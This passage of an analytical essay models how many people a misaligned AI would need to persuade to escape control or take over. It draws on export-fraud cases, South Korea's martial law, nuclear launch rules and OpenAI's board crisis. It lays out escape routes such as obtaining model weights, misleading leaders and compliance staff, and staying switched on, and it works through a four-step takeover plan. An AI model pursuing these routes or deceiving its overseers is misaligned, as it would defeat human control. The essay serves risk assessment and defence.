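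Two of the three defendants worked for the seller, the server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in Taiwan. The third, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang hasn't appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro isn't a defendant and has said its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

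As the orders grew, the company's compliance staff held back shipments and started audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When the staff wanted to know whether the customer had enough data center space for so many servers, they allegedly received false leases.

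The defendants also allegedly showed non-working replicas to the company's auditors and prepared some of the replicas for a government inspection. The inspectors were supposed to be an independent check, but if the charges are true, the people under suspicion chose what they saw. An inspector who picked a few servers at random and switched them on would probably have discovered the fraud. A compliance officer who called the data center's landlord might have discovered it too.

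The charges name three people, but if prosecutors are right, at least six must have known about the scheme. Prosecutors also describe another broker, who helped prepare the replicas, and at least two executives of the Southeast Asian company. The friendly auditor might be a seventh. Workers at a shipping company repacked the servers, but they may have been *unwitting helpers*, people who do a step for what looks like an ordinary reason without knowing its purpose.

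A newer case shows how the number of people charged can understate the number a scheme required. In October 2026, prosecutors charged just one man with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He owned a technology company, so he may not have needed anyone else's approval to place an order. But somebody still had to sell, ship and receive the servers, whether or not they knew where the servers were going.

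CRN thinks the server maker in the Zheng case was probably Super Micro too. If so, the same company stopped three outsiders and allegedly failed to stop two of its own managers at around the same time. The number of conspirators alone can't explain the difference. Unlike Zheng's group, Liaw and Chang were senior enough to pressure the people checking the orders.

That makes a sales executive at a hardware company more useful for an AI to persuade than an outside buyer. Like most people who signed in the petition experiments, he may also be easier to persuade because he already wants what the AI is asking for.

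An executive who had been persuaded to believe sincerely in a sale might argue with the compliance staff until they released the shipment, but he would be unlikely to fill a warehouse with replica servers to fool an inspector. An inspection could therefore catch a sale that got past the compliance hold, but only if the servers had gone somewhere they shouldn't be. If the AI's plan is for the customer to install and use the servers in its own data center, the inspector will find them all in place and write a favorable report.

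### Software and model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. For an AI trying to escape its developer's control, getting a copy of the weights may matter more than buying anything, because one person can rent the eight chips needed to run it. Preventing such an escape therefore depends mainly on the people who control access to the weights.

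AI companies have started to use dual authorization. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required two people's authorization. This is safer than relying on one person, but both people may well use the same model every day. If that model is trying to escape, it can give them both the same false reason to grant access.

Fewer people have to agree to a new copy of a model if its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Only the person who runs the copy has to agree, not anyone at the developer.

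Companies usually protect their software with code review. An engineer writes a change, and a colleague has to approve it before it goes into the product, so two people must agree. Unlike most second signatories, the reviewer can read and test the code herself instead of relying on the engineer's description. How carefully she checks depends on how busy she is and how long the change is. If an AI system does the reviewing, the engineer may be the only person who has to agree.

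Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, can require even fewer people to approve a change. Large companies depend on some projects in which a single volunteer, the maintainer, decides which changes to accept. A contributor to one such project, the compression tool XZ Utils, spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, then added a backdoor in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer who had no part in approving the code found it a few weeks later, after noticing that some logins were slightly slow.

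In a July 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a model tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept harmful code, but people stopped it.

In both cases people caught the problem, but in the first they caught it only after the maintainer had trustingly let the code in. Thousands of strangers can examine open-source code, which is a safeguard that a private purchase lacks. But nobody has to examine it, and the engineer who found the XZ backdoor did so by accident.

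### Screening in the mail-order scenario

Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario includes only one knowing helper, the person who mixes the products. Shortly after he published it, a group of large synthetic DNA suppliers adopted a common screening standard, and many suppliers now screen both customers and orders. They confirm that each buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to order. Software then compares the order with records of known dangers, and a specialist reviews anything it flags.

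An order from a new customer might require two or three people to agree instead of one. A supplier's employee has to accept the customer, and a university's purchasing office may also have to approve the account. If the order is flagged, a specialist would have to agree too, and perhaps a university safety officer. But when an established customer places an order that raises no alert, software may clear it without anyone looking. An AI that persuaded a scientist with an existing account could therefore need no one else's agreement.

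Screening orders against records of known dangers probably wouldn't help much in Yudkowsky's story, because the AI has invented a machine that nobody has built before. Screening customers depends less on recognizing the product, since the supplier can ask who wants it and why. A persuaded scientist would answer honestly and might sound convincing, so the supplier would learn more by asking somebody else at the university.

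Governments have mostly encouraged screening without requiring it of everyone. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal money were to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The UK issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025. A supplier that didn't need government-funded customers could therefore operate for years with weak screening or none.

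In the best-known test of compliance, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working with the FBI's approval, placed orders that effective screening should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. The test covered one kind of order, and suppliers may have improved since the researchers described it in 2024. Even so, the result means an assessor shouldn't add a person to the count just because a supplier says it screens.

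Better average compliance would help less here than it does with money, because an AI raising billions of dollars needs many companies to pay, while Yudkowsky's AI may need only one careless laboratory. If 34 of the 38 suppliers had refused, four would still have filled the order. The worst supplier therefore matters more than the typical one, which is a strong argument for rules that cover every supplier.

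This advantage depends on the technical leap in the story. Without that leap, the AI would need an equipped laboratory, trained staff and probably months of experiments. The staff would see the results as they came in, and each of them could ask what the work was for or refuse to continue.

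## Orders from the top: companies, governments and armed forces

Laboratory staff can each refuse to continue with an experiment, but most will probably carry on if the director tells them to. An AI that persuaded the director might not have to persuade the staff. Companies, governments and armed forces mostly work the same way, because the person in command can override other people's decisions. If one persuaded leader can make everyone else act, the objection that an AI would have to persuade several people is much weaker.

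### Why an AI might start with a leader

The post *slightly super persuasion will do* argues from history that an AI could in principle pick an ambitious person, help him win power and then rule through him, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each came to command a state. In this account, the AI would back several such people at once and concentrate on those who make progress. A dictator could then order people to build whatever the AI needed, much as Stalin ordered an atomic bomb. One objection is that dictators are mostly lucky. The post's answer is that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too.

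These examples show how much a commander can order. They are weaker evidence that persuading one person is enough, because Lenin and Hitler each needed a large party of people who wanted them to win. The post also accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. An AI that first persuades an outsider still has to help him win over many others.

An AI would save effort by starting with someone who already commands others. According to the post, the most obvious targets are the heads of AI companies, since they tend to expect good things from AI and to favor what they helped create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to an enormous number of people. But the post moves quickly from a persuaded chief executive to a company that works for the AI, with little about what thousands of employees would notice or refuse to do.

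### Leaders and their advisers

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives an example of how an AI might win over a leader. A busy politician hears from her AI that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report criticizes his record, and constituents write to demand what he advised against. The AI has shaped much of this evidence. She also remembers a serious mistake she made by ignoring the AI, so she believes it. In the shared-error model, she has several sources, but c is close to 1.

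*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that a powerful AI could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3. The post assumes the worst about the AI's motives and that nobody has taken precautions. Under those assumptions, it concludes that the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, on specific decisions, while people may have to stay vigilant all the time.

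One reader replied that AIs would probably be in much the same position as human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats their own field studies and sometimes have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, but democracies have survived this. The reader expected AI persuasion to cause problems of a similar size, unless leaders could no longer understand what was happening and had to defer to the AI on almost everything.

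The author answered that an AI would be the leader's executive assistant as well as an adviser, summarizing many of the documents and conversations that reach the leader. Human advisers find it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and leaders have so far done most of the important thinking about whether to believe them. The reader then accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable AIs, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this.

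For an assessor, the word matters less than how much the leader finds out without the AI's help. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied a similar question in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, which often belongs to whoever has the information.

In their model, a leader and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The leader succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the leader learns the answer, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, she approves his suggestion, because some projects are disastrous and she'd be foolish to choose blindly. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

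(1 − E)·e

although the leader keeps all the formal authority. If E is 0.5 and e is 0.6, he effectively decides 30% of the time. If she is busier and he is better informed, so that E is 0.1 and e is 0.95, the figure is about 86%.

In the model, the leader might also stop investigating projects herself if she has a good adviser. Let α be the chance that the subordinate's favorite project is also the best one for her. Her gain from learning for herself which project is best is then proportional to 1 − αe. This is 1 with no adviser but about 0.15 with an adviser for whom α is 0.9 and e is 0.95, so even a sensible leader will spend her time on something else. But she can only estimate α from experience, and it would seem high for a misaligned AI that had given good advice for years.

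This supports the post's case that leaders will have good reasons to trust a capable AI. But real authority can limit what the AI gains. In the basic model, the subordinate carries out whatever project the leader picks. In practice, subordinates can delay, ask for the order in writing or do only part of what they were told, and the leader usually can't do their work herself.

### When subordinates obey

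People mostly obey orders that look lawful and routine. American military law encourages this by letting soldiers presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An officer who orders a battalion to move to another base doesn't have to convince anyone that the move is wise.

People are more likely to refuse an order when it is clearly extraordinary or when others are already refusing, as in Milgram's experiment. But Hofling's study of nurses suggests that subordinates cannot be relied on to refuse an improper order.

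To test this on a real organization, we need a case in which the leader was fully convinced and the order was extreme. One such case occurred in South Korea on the night of December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. Nobody had to persuade Yoon, so the leader's probability of agreeing was 1, and the case shows what everyone else did.

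### South Korea's martial law

The first control was the cabinet, which has to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon called 11 of its members to his office shortly before he declared it. Several later testified that he simply told them his decision, according to *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The Constitutional Court found that they had no opportunity to give their opinions and that he went ahead without the required countersignatures, according to the translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025).

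The control failed because the people who carried out the next steps didn't wait for the signatures. Requiring the CFO's approval is equally useless if a treasury officer releases money without checking for it.

Yoon's orders then had mixed results. The table combines the Constitutional Court's findings with an account by Yoomin Won of Seoul National University, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025).

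| Order | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Send troops to the Assembly | The defense minister and army commanders | Troops went, and some broke windows to get in |
| Fly helicopters across Seoul | A colonel who controlled the airspace | He refused three times, which delayed them by 40 minutes |
| Block access to the Assembly | The national police chief | Police closed it off, but some lawmakers climbed the walls |
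| Drag lawmakers out | The special forces chief and other officers | Nobody dragged them out |
| Find or arrest politicians and others | The counterintelligence commander, the police chief and a deputy intelligence chief | The commander asked for help, but the other two did not cooperate |
| Inspect the election commission's computers | Several military units | Soldiers entered and recorded the systems, although military lawyers had objected to a seizure |

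Most commanders obeyed the order to send troops, an order that was alarming in context but resembled their ordinary work. One army corps kept its troops back after its legal director advised that the order was illegal. Resistance was much stronger once the orders involved using physical force on lawmakers.

The special forces chief, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, sent his troops to parliament when the defense minister told him to, but said he defied an order to drag the lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The minister had phoned him at least ten times that day to press for the deployment, by Kwak's account in The Korea Times (2024). Kwak also said he had discussed with his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut off the electricity, and that they clearly told him no, according to The Asia Business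 Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*.

The witnesses disagree on some points. Kwak said he never relayed the order, according to NPR's *After trying to impose martial law* (2024), but a brigade commander testified that he did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Yoon denied giving the order, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025), although the Constitutional Court found that he had. Once the attempt had failed, officers had good reason to emphasize their refusals, so their accounts deserve some skepticism. Still, if Kwak did relay the order, his subordinates didn't carry it out, so the check worked one level below him.

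The colonel who held up the helicopters is the clearest example of an independent check. He refused because the people requesting passage wouldn't say clearly what the flight was for. His job allowed him to ask and he had the power to refuse, so he didn't need a view about martial law.

His refusal mattered because time was short. Yoon had declared martial law at 22:27, the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, and the lawmakers voted at 01:02 to demand its end. The delay left the soldiers on board with 82 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours.

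All 190 lawmakers present voted against martial law, more than the 151 they needed, and the cabinet lifted it about six hours after the declaration. The Assembly was outside President Yoon's chain of command, so he couldn't order it to agree. The officers' refusals gave the Assembly time to vote but wouldn't have ended martial law on their own. In April 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none. It concluded that the quick vote had been possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police."

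### Warnings, sincerity and punishment

The generals did not warn the public, though at least two of them later testified that they had heard the president talk about emergency powers months before. *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses* (Lim, 2025) reports that the counterintelligence commander, Yeo In-hyung, said he knelt at a dinner in May or June 2024 and begged Yoon to drop the idea. Kwak described a similar conversation on October 1. Yet on the night itself Kwak sent troops, and Yeo asked the intelligence service to help locate politicians. An assessor shouldn't treat private objections as a sign that someone will refuse the eventual order.

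The military had already carried out an order that looked more like its normal work. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in prison over drone flights into North Korea. It found that he had approved them to provoke the North and create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Sending drones over hostile territory is recognizably a military task, and the people who flew them needn't have known what it was for. An assessor can probably learn more from the difference between that order and the order to drag out lawmakers than from the number of people involved in either.

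Yoon may have been partly sincere, which makes his case more useful for thinking about a leader misled by an AI. The Constitutional Court accepted that he had probably felt a heavy responsibility and seen the government as paralyzed. But the court required an actual crisis, and a president's belief that there was one wasn't enough, as Judge Eungi Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. Such a rule still works when the leader honestly believes something false, provided that somebody with the power to stop him checks the facts in time.

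The criminal courts have since made disobedience look wiser. In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors want the death penalty, and an appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence he received partly for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate (ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026)).

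Not every prosecution has succeeded. In November, the Supreme Court overturned former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding the declaration and sent the case back to a lower court. It ruled 9–3 that prosecutors hadn't proved he summoned ministers in order to help Yoon. A week later, the court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a perjury charge (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

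Kwak said he had considered the legal danger to the soldiers who would have had to remove the lawmakers. But the threat of punishment restrains people only if they think the attempt might fail. Someone who believes the leader will win may worry more about being punished for refusing.

One failed attempt in South Korea can't establish how often armed forces refuse such orders. South Koreans remembered military rule and could watch events live on television. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress, and the army supported him. He had already secured the agreement of his commanders, whose refusal could have stopped him. A leader acting on an AI's advice could also win over his commanders beforehand if he had time to prepare.

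### Nuclear launch orders

American nuclear launch crews have much less information for judging their orders than the Korean officers, who could see roughly what theirs would lead to. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor any adviser has to agree. He may consult whomever he likes, then identifies himself with a code that he keeps on a card. Military staff send his order to the crews in an encrypted message.

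In an underground center that controls land-based missiles, two officers compare a launch order with codes kept in a safe. If the codes match, both must act together to launch. Normally a second center must also give the command, so four officers are involved. They confirm that the order is authentic but do not review whether it is wise.

The two-person rule protects well against an officer who has gone rogue or been fooled by an AI, because he would still need his partner's help and a valid order. But it does almost nothing if an AI has fooled the president, because the order would be genuine and the codes would match.

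The launch system was designed this way because a missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and an enemy might be more willing to strike first if it expected American crews to spend that time arguing. Requiring more people to judge the order would stop some mistaken launches but might also stop a retaliation that the country's strategy depends on. This is the trade-off in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

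Missile crews learn in training that assessing the president's judgment is not their job. In 1973, Major Harold Hering asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Officers closer to the president have more room to object. In 2017, General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would tell the president if a launch order was illegal, and they would work out a lawful alternative. An order to strike without a preceding crisis might well meet such resistance. But an unwise order can be legal, and the president could dismiss a general who refused. Nobody knows how often senior officers would refuse, since no president has tested them with a real order.

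In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out handing the decision to a machine, but it does not help much if an AI's briefing has given the human who decides a false picture of an attack.

A launch would be of little use to an AI that needed working data centers, so the example matters mainly because it shows which people count as a check on a decision. Officers below a single decision-maker check her judgment only if they are allowed to question the order and know enough to do so. Otherwise they only confirm that she gave it. The finance staff who carried out the order from Fideuram's chairman seem to have been in the same position.

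### OpenAI's board and its staff

Most chief executives have less power than a president ordering a launch, because a board of directors can remove them. OpenAI's board tried to do so in November 2023, when four of its six directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who lost that post and resigned from the company the same day.

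OpenAI's board had clear formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and on paper only four directors had to agree. But the board gave staff few details of its reasons. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Greg Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days of the vote, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

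The employees had authority because the company was worth little without them. Some also had money at stake, since a planned sale of staff shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Korean officers' power had the same source, because they did work that the person giving orders couldn't do himself. But the officers in Seoul held back a leader, while OpenAI's employees restored one whom the board had dismissed.

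The employees' ability to undo Altman's dismissal in five days matters whether or not the board was right about him. Suppose directors come to believe that an AI has misled their chief executive. A majority of the board can remove him, but the removal will last only if enough employees accept it. The directors would have to show their evidence quickly to people who may admire him and use the same AI every day. But employees with that much power could also resist an extraordinary order from the chief executive, if they recognized it as extraordinary.

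Boards are weaker still where a founder controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, so other shareholders can't outvote him, and he can replace directors who oppose him. At Alphabet, which owns Google, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half the votes between them. To gain lasting control over the choice of directors, an AI would have to persuade one person at Meta and probably two at Alphabet. At a company with thousands of small shareholders and an independent board, it might have to persuade most of the directors.

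Directors at a founder-controlled company can still reject a particular deal, and other shareholders can sue. This may delay a large acquisition for months, but it would have little effect on the many decisions that never reach the board, such as which team gets more computing power.

### Who to count when a leader gives the order

For a routine order, an assessor should count only the leader. For an extraordinary one, the assessor should also count the smallest group of people needed to carry it out. Both counts should include anyone outside the chain of command who must agree first, such as a licensing officer. The assessor should make a separate estimate for people who can undo the act in time, like the Korean lawmakers.

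The assessor can tell the two kinds of order apart by asking the people who would receive the order whether they have carried out a similar one in the past year, and what they would know about its purpose. If an order seems routine to each recipient, even though the plan behind it is extraordinary, the recipients are unwitting helpers and add almost nothing to the count.

The people who carry out the order have a different probability from the leader's. The AI has to persuade the leader, with probability p, but the others only have to obey the leader, with probability q. If an order needs m people and they decide independently, it succeeds with probability

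p·q^m

Suppose there is a 30% chance of persuading a leader to give an order, and three other people must carry it out. If the order is routine, each of them is almost certain to comply, so the chance of success is still about 30%. If the order is extraordinary and each has an independent 50% chance of complying, the chance of success falls to about 4%.

A leader whose order is refused can often find someone else to carry it out. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order that evening. If the leader in the example can try two people for each of the three jobs, the chance that someone will do each job rises from 50% to 75%, and the overall chance rises from about 4% to about 13%. A leader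 who can replace reluctant staff with AI systems might not need to ask people at all.

Suppose the head of an AI company wrongly believes that an outside partner urgently needs a copy of its best model. Two employees must authorize any access to the weights. If the company sends models to partners every month, both will probably approve the request, and the assessor should count only the chief executive as someone who must be persuaded. If the company has never let the weights leave its own computers, the count is three, as long as the two employees know that and the chief executive can't give their access to someone more willing.

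## From single steps to a whole plan

Sending a model's weights to an outside partner would let the AI run on the partner's computers, but the AI would still need money, more machines and people to maintain them. A takeover plan therefore has several steps, and someone who refuses at one step can warn the people at the next. An assessor has to add up the number of people who must agree across all the steps, then consider what happens if someone refuses.

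### A plan in four steps

In an invented plan, an AI that starts with nothing first needs about $210 million. It would spend $20 million renting 760 advanced chips for a year, $170 million on 750 servers of its own, and the rest on staff, space and electricity. It then has to stop anyone from switching it off. The table shows how many people must go along with each step, counting each person only once.

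| Step | Low count | What the low count assumes | High count | What the high count assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | 1 | A rich person puts their own money into a company they own | 11 | Seven people at an existing company agree to invest in a new firm. One person opens the firm's account and three bank employees approve it |
| Large-scale computing | 2 | The rich person orders the chips, and a salesperson and a credit analyst accept. The AI's weights are public | 11 | Six people at the new firm, two at the cloud provider, and three at the AI's developer, which keeps the weights private |
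| Hardware and staff | 3 | A salesperson, a compliance employee and a data center operator accept the order. The staff never ask what the machines are for | 13 | The same three, plus ten staff who understand enough to refuse |
| Protection from shutdown | 0 | Nobody outside suspects anything | 8 | The heads of the electricity and internet suppliers, a regulator, a judge, a police chief, the head of government and two foreign leaders all leave the AI running |
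| Total | 6 | | 43 | |

In the low count, five of the six people check only whether the order is genuine and the customer can pay. If the rich person has a 30% chance of agreeing and each of the others has a 95% chance, the chance that all six agree is 23%.

In the high count, about 33 people have some reason to ask what the plan is for. Directors often take their view from the CFO, so multiplying 33 separate probabilities would give a number that is far too low. If everyone at each of the three companies follows a single leader, and each leader agrees with probability 0.3, the chance that all three agree is 2.7%, before counting the ten staff and the eight outsiders.

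The AI is equally persuasive in both cases (p is 0.3), so the difference between 23% and less than 3% comes from assumptions about who holds the money, who has the weights and how curious the staff are. A takeover story that depends on all of the low assumptions at once is much less likely than any one of them, so it is useful to check how many a story makes.

The plan also achieves less than the low count suggests. It ends with about 6,800 chips, while leading AI companies train models on 50,000 or more. Six people might be enough to set up a medium-sized computing business, but that is a long way from decisive power.

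The last step, staying switched on, favors the defenders more than the others do, because the AI needs everybody who could switch it off to leave it alone. When it seeks money or chips, it only needs somebody to say yes, and it can look elsewhere after a refusal. If eight people could each shut it down, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that none of them does is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

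### When a refusal becomes a report

These counts treat a refusal only as a failure to get agreement. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that some people are harder to persuade than others, so every attempt also risks leaking part of the plan.

Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and never runs out of people to approach. Each agrees with probability 0.1. Each person who refuses reports the approach with probability 0.05, and the first report ends the whole plan. If the AI needs only one consent, an approach can go three ways:

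- The person agrees (10%).
- The person refuses and reports it (90% × 5%, or 4.5%).
- The person refuses and says nothing (85.5%), and the AI tries somebody else.

Silent refusals only delay the outcome, so the result depends on whether an agreement or a report comes first. The chance that an agreement comes first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%.

Now suppose three people at the same organization must agree, one after another, and the AI moves to a new organization as soon as anyone refuses. All three agree with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Every other attempt ends with exactly one refusal, so the chance of a report is 0.999 × 0.05, or just under 0.05. A report is therefore about 50 times as likely as a success, and the probability that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.04995), or about 2%.

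With k consents and a reporting rate of r, the formula is

p^k / (p^k + r(1 − p^k))

The AI's chance of success is 2% even with an unlimited number of organizations to try. If nobody ever reported it, a thousand attempts would give it a 63% chance. But on average it gets through only about 20 organizations before it succeeds or someone reports it.

The result depends heavily on the reporting rate and on whether a refusal sends the AI back to the beginning. If many people in the organization could fill each place, the AI may be able to keep the first two consents while it looks for a replacement for the third person. Three separate searches then have to succeed, each with a 69% chance, so the overall chance is 0.69³, or about 33%. The last column of the table shows this case.

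| Share of refusers who report | One consent | Two in sequence | Three in sequence | Three, keeping earlier consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% | 77% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 2% | 33% |
| 21% | 35% | 5% | 0.5% | 4% |

Shared errors are as damaging here as in a single step. If the three approvers share one judgment 30% of the time (c = 0.3), the chance that all of them agree rises from 0.001 to about 0.031, and the AI's chance of succeeding before a report rises from 2% to 39%.

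The 5% and 21% in the table come from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, as quoted by the security company DomainTools. The report found that 5% of users reported phishing emails (messages meant to trick them into clicking a link or giving up a password) at baseline, and about 21% did after recent training. Training can therefore cut the AI's chances by a factor of four when it needs three consents, even if it doesn't change how many people agree.

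Email fraud also offers a rough check on the 0.1 for agreement. In simulated attacks, the median click rate was 1.4% by email and 2% by phone, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the AI's chance of getting one consent before a report from 69% to 29%. But a crude email is much less persuasive than an assistant someone has trusted for a year, and clicking a link is a smaller step than approving a payment, so 0.02 could be too low or too high.

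Both numbers can be far higher when a person in authority makes the request in a laboratory. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request to 149 people. Of these, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the experimenter to a higher authority. So about 39% of those who didn't comply reported, nearly eight times the 5% assumed above. But this reporting would hardly have helped, because so many people complied that the formula still gives a 68% chance of collecting three consents before a report.

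Asking staff what they would do is not a reliable way to estimate the reporting rate. When Bocchiaro and his co-authors described the situation to another 138 people, only 4% thought they would obey.

### What happens to a report

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that one report ends the plan. A report can end the plan only if someone reads it, believes it, sees that it concerns more than one odd conversation, and has the power to act in time.

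This went badly at the FBI's forensic laboratory. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, recounts that Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unsound methods between 1992 and 1997. They ignored him, and the problem became public only in 1998. Whitehurst was persistent, but the people who received his letters were responsible for the methods he was criticizing.

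A report can also stop one attempt without stopping the whole plan. In the alleged $129 million impersonation scheme, the New York bank stopped a payment, but that didn't protect the Rhode Island bank a month later. Even if only one in 20 of the scheme's thousands of targets had told somebody, there would have been at least 100 reports, yet the scheme allegedly continued for more than a year and a half. Companies have little reason to tell each other about a strange request they turned down.

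An organization that makes reporting easier may also get more false reports. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which easily obtained protection increased both truthful and fraudulent claims, and the fraudulent ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. Staff may also not report misconduct if they expect little to happen as a result. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment in which misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, and almost nobody reported it.

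An assessor can allow for all this by multiplying the reporting rate by the chance that a report leads anyone to stop the plan. If only one report in ten leads someone to stop it, an r of 5% becomes 0.5%. The AI's chance of success then rises from 69% to 96% when it needs one consent, and from 2% to 17% when it needs three.

In one respect, a report about an AI could be more powerful than a report about a criminal gang. The gang's victims don't know who they're dealing with, but an employee usually knows which assistant she was talking to. If her report reaches the developer and somebody there takes it seriously, the developer may be able to look for similar conversations and switch off every copy it runs. It can't switch off copies on other people's machines, so the report has to arrive before the computing step of the plan succeeds. The report also has to be recognizable as a warning, because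 if an employee writes that the assistant keeps bringing up the same purchase, the help desk may treat it as a software fault.

### How long a group can keep a secret

The people who agree may talk too. In the same paper, Grimes offers a formula for how long a conspiracy of a given size can last. Let x be the chance that any one member exposes it in a year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know the secret and N stays the same, the chance of exposure within t years is

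L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − x)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − x)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of leaks that expose the secret, so the chance that it is still secret falls by the same proportion each year.

Grimes estimated x from three scandals that were exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

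| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated x per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest of these values, up to 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with a risk of exposure below 5%. Over a century, the limit falls to 125 people.

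Grimes had mistakenly also applied the formula to groups that shrink as members die, where the yearly rate changes. The resulting curves rose and then fell, as if a secret that was already out could become secret again. Within days, nmrqip explained the error in an online comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), and credited Adam Jacobs with pointing it out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced t(1 − (1 − x)^N) with the integral of the yearly rate over time, so that the risk of exposure can only rise. For a single event whose participants were 40 years old on average, the corrected model gives a risk above 5% within ten years once about 1,328 people are involved. The results for groups of constant size didn't change.

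The correction leaves a bigger problem, which Martin Robbins raised in the same online discussion. There are only three cases, and one gives a value more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defense for a huge conspiracy. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected model and the same low estimate of x to show that a secret shared by nearly 900,000 drug company employees would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks.

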